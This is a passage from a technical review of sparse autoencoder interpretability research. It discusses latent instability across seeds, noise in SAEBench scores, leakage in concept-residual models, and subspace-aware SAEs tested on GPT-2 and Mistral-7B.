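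Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the initialisation. The latents that almost never recurred across runs were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the most stable ones, so they weren't dense latents. The reproducible subspaces they occupied had an effective rank of about 60% of the activation's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents, which is far larger than a 24-dimensional branch. About 8% of latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens of training.

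To see whether a shared subspace could cause this, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. Eighty features had generic directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly with every seed. They could find the plane without finding the right directions inside it, and the features there reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

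This example shows how a split could improve nearly every score by relabelling. If the eight features are drawn uniformly at random, each feature is present in only 8% of activations, but at least one of the 20 features in the plane is present in about 84%, so the plane looks dense. A developer could assign it a two-dimensional dense component, which would reduce the average number of sparse features to represent from 8 to 6.4. The unstable latents would disappear, and the remaining latents would match the true features almost perfectly. But the 20 real, sparse features in the plane would be hidden in two unlabelled coefficients.

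Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents recurred across seeds, yet automatic explanations of them could still score well. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a latent corresponds to something the language model learned. Tests of the split should measure both stability and interpretability, for the dense part as well as the dictionary.

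### How reliable the benchmarks are

Much of the evidence that splits and whitening improve the dictionary comes from SAEBench scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of them. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, ran each evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, changing only the evaluation's random seed. The last column gives the smallest difference that a comparison of two single runs can reliably detect.

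| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Single-latent probing, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Single-latent probing, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |

These thresholds account only for noise in the evaluation, and retraining the SAE adds more noise. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAE designs with three seeds each. On single-latent probing with the smaller set of datasets, a different design scored best with each seed, so a developer who trained each design once would have been choosing mostly by luck.

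Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation have worse problems than noise. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin also tested the scores on synthetic activations with known features. With ten latents ablated, targeted probe perturbation had essentially no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. A perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal. Chanin recommends using neither score.

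This weakens part of the case for the low-rank branch, because Deng and colleagues reported better targeted probe perturbation at the same layer. Their probing result is more credible if the gain is larger than the noise. Whitening raised single-latent probing by about 0.055, averaged over ten pairs of SAEs for each design, well above the threshold for a single pair. Whitening's improvements on the other two scores are now weak evidence.

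Even on the synthetic data, probing scores did not always reflect how well an SAE had recovered the true directions. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features it had room to learn, although recovery differed considerably between SAEs.

Chanin's synthetic activations are sums of sparse features plus a constant vector. Adding a dense subspace to them would test the splitting methods directly, because the experimenter would know which part of each activation was dense. They could then measure whether a split improves recovery of the sparse features, and how much of those features ends up in the dense component.

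### Leakage into the unlabelled part

Researchers who build concept bottleneck models have studied a similar problem with labelled concepts. Such a model first predicts human-defined concepts, such as a bird's beak shape, then uses only these to predict an answer, such as the species. If the concepts leave out something important, accuracy falls, so developers add a residual, or side channel. This lets unlabelled information bypass the concepts, much as a dense component lets information bypass a dictionary. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that an unrestricted channel may carry information about the concepts as well as extra information about the answer.

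*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by swapping one part at a time. In one experiment, the model sorted images into 100 classes, and the concepts were 20 groups of five classes each. Knowing the correct group alone gives 20% accuracy, so the residual was needed only to choose among the five classes in that group.

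| Accuracy | Normal | Correct concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 11% | 20% | 1% | not applicable |
| Plain residual | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| Residual with a penalty on correlation with the concepts | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
| Residual with a penalty on mutual information with the concepts | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |

All three models with a residual look equally good in normal use. But swapping in the concepts of a random image barely lowers the accuracy of the model with a plain residual, so that residual must contain most of the information about the group. Penalising correlation didn't fix this, but penalising mutual information, which also measures nonlinear dependence, made the model rely on the concepts much more.

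The failure of the correlation penalty matters for *Priors in Time*, which makes the novel part of each activation perpendicular to the predicted part. Perpendicular vectors can still contain the same information. If a feature always adds (1, 0) to one part and (0, 1) to the other, either part alone is enough to tell that the feature is present.

Leakage is also easy to overlook. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that it doesn't directly harm a model's performance. Similarly, an SAE whose dense component has absorbed sparse concepts could have excellent reconstruction and few dense latents.

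Models may use an unlabelled side channel even when they don't need one. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured how often a prediction stays the same when the side channel no longer depends on the input. In one task, the model had to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits, which are enough to determine the sum. Models trained only for accuracy still relied heavily on the side channel. Penalising this reliance let models with a flexible final stage use the concepts instead, with little loss of accuracy. Models with a linear final stage couldn't do this, because their side channel also made up for what a linear function can't compute.

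Debot and Marra also distinguish between whether people can understand a function and whether they can understand its inputs. A linear layer that reads the answer from one unlabelled neuron is a simple function of something nobody can interpret. A low-rank branch has the same weakness, because people can inspect its matrices without knowing what its coefficients represent.

The swap test could be adapted to SAEs by combining the sparse latents for a token in one text with the dense coefficients for a token at the same position in another, then running the rest of the language model on the result. If the dictionary has a latent for positive sentiment but the predictions follow the sentiment of the text that supplied the dense coefficients, the dense part must contain information about sentiment too. Training a probe on the dense coefficients alone would be easier, but it wouldn't show whether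 the model uses that information.

Some overlap is legitimate, since a probe could partly predict greetings from a dense component that contained only position. The right baseline is what position alone can predict. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* uses a similar correction. It compares a classifier trained on the model's predicted concepts with one trained on the true labels and counts only the difference as leakage. SAEs don't come with true labels, so researchers can test only for concepts they think of.

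### Sparse groups instead of a dense component

Structure that doesn't fit single directions may still be sparse. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that many features occupy several dimensions but are active on few tokens. In Mistral-7B, for example, the activations for the twelve months form a ring. Describing the ring takes at least two dimensions, but they are needed only where the text mentions a month.

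An ordinary SAE can split such a feature into many latents. Suppose a feature has $d$ dimensions and length $t$, and the SAE can use only $k < d$ latents for it at once. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for small enough errors $\varepsilon$, the number of directions $N$ needed satisfies

$$N \geq C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle of radius 10 and one direction at a time, an error of at most 1 takes 16 lines through the centre, and an error of at most 0.5 takes 32. With two directions at a time, two lines are enough for perfect reconstruction.

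An SAE with 64 active latents could easily use two of them for a ring, so this bound alone doesn't explain splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi add an argument about the L1 penalty. Representing the point (5, 5) with the two axes gives a penalty of 10, while a single diagonal latent gives about 7.1, so extra directions can lower the penalty even when the axes are sufficient. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't cover TopK.

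Their Subspace-Aware SAE (SASA) selects groups of directions instead of single ones. The GPT-2 version has 4,096 groups of six. For each token, the encoder computes six numbers per group and keeps the 20 groups whose numbers form the longest vectors. Within those groups, all six numbers can be positive or negative. A nuclear norm penalty encourages a group to use fewer dimensions when six aren't necessary. The comparison SAEs also had 24,576 directions and 120 active coefficients per token.

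| Measure on GPT-2 | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption of first-letter features (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption for families such as weekdays (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy at identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Loss recovered | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Automated interpretability | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Group width seems to matter for families. With groups of two instead of six, mean family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary SAE. However, the member test somewhat favours SASA. One task, for example, is to identify which weekday a text mentions, using one group or up to six latents chosen for detecting weekdays in general. An ordinary SAE might have a separate latent for Monday that this selection misses.

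Some of the difference could also come from training, because SASA received normalised activations and the ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 did not.

However, the share of the loss that SASA fails to recover is about four times that of the best ordinary SAE. Its interpretability score is also five points lower, well beyond the 1.6-point threshold that Chanin measured on a different SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that one description may not fit a group that contains several related values.

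Their interventions on Mistral-7B are more convincing because they include good controls. Removing the part of the activation inside the month group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, while the random control left it at 86.1%. In other prompts, adding a vector from the month group raised the probability from 5.6% to as much as 78.7%. Random vectors of the same length, or vectors from the weekday group, raised it to at most 8.3%. Studies of dense components could use the same controls.

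SASA also needs fewer bits. Naming a group takes 12 bits and sending its six signed numbers takes 48, so 20 groups take 1,200 bits. By the same simple formula, 120 latents out of 24,576 take about 2,590 bits. All of the saving comes from naming 20 groups instead of 120 latents. Unlike the code for always-active pairs, SASA's code depends on a substantive claim about which directions occur together. The lower reconstruction quality is a reason to doubt that the claim holds everywhere.

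Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't provide meaningful coordinates inside it, and they often rely on manual inspection. But an explanation can work without such coordinates. For example, the months stay in calendar order around their ring however one rotates the axes. An explanation of a dense component could likewise describe a shape or a function without labelling each coefficient.

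A dense component can be treated as a group that is active on every token. SASA allows such groups, because the same group can rank in the top 20 every time. Measuring how often each group is active would help to decide whether the dense component is real or a mixture of sparse features. If four six-dimensional groups were active on almost every token and together spanned the 24 dimensions that Deng and colleagues found, that result would support a real dense component. If many rarely active groups covered that subspace instead, the dense component would have been merging sparse features, as it would with the 20 features in the plane.
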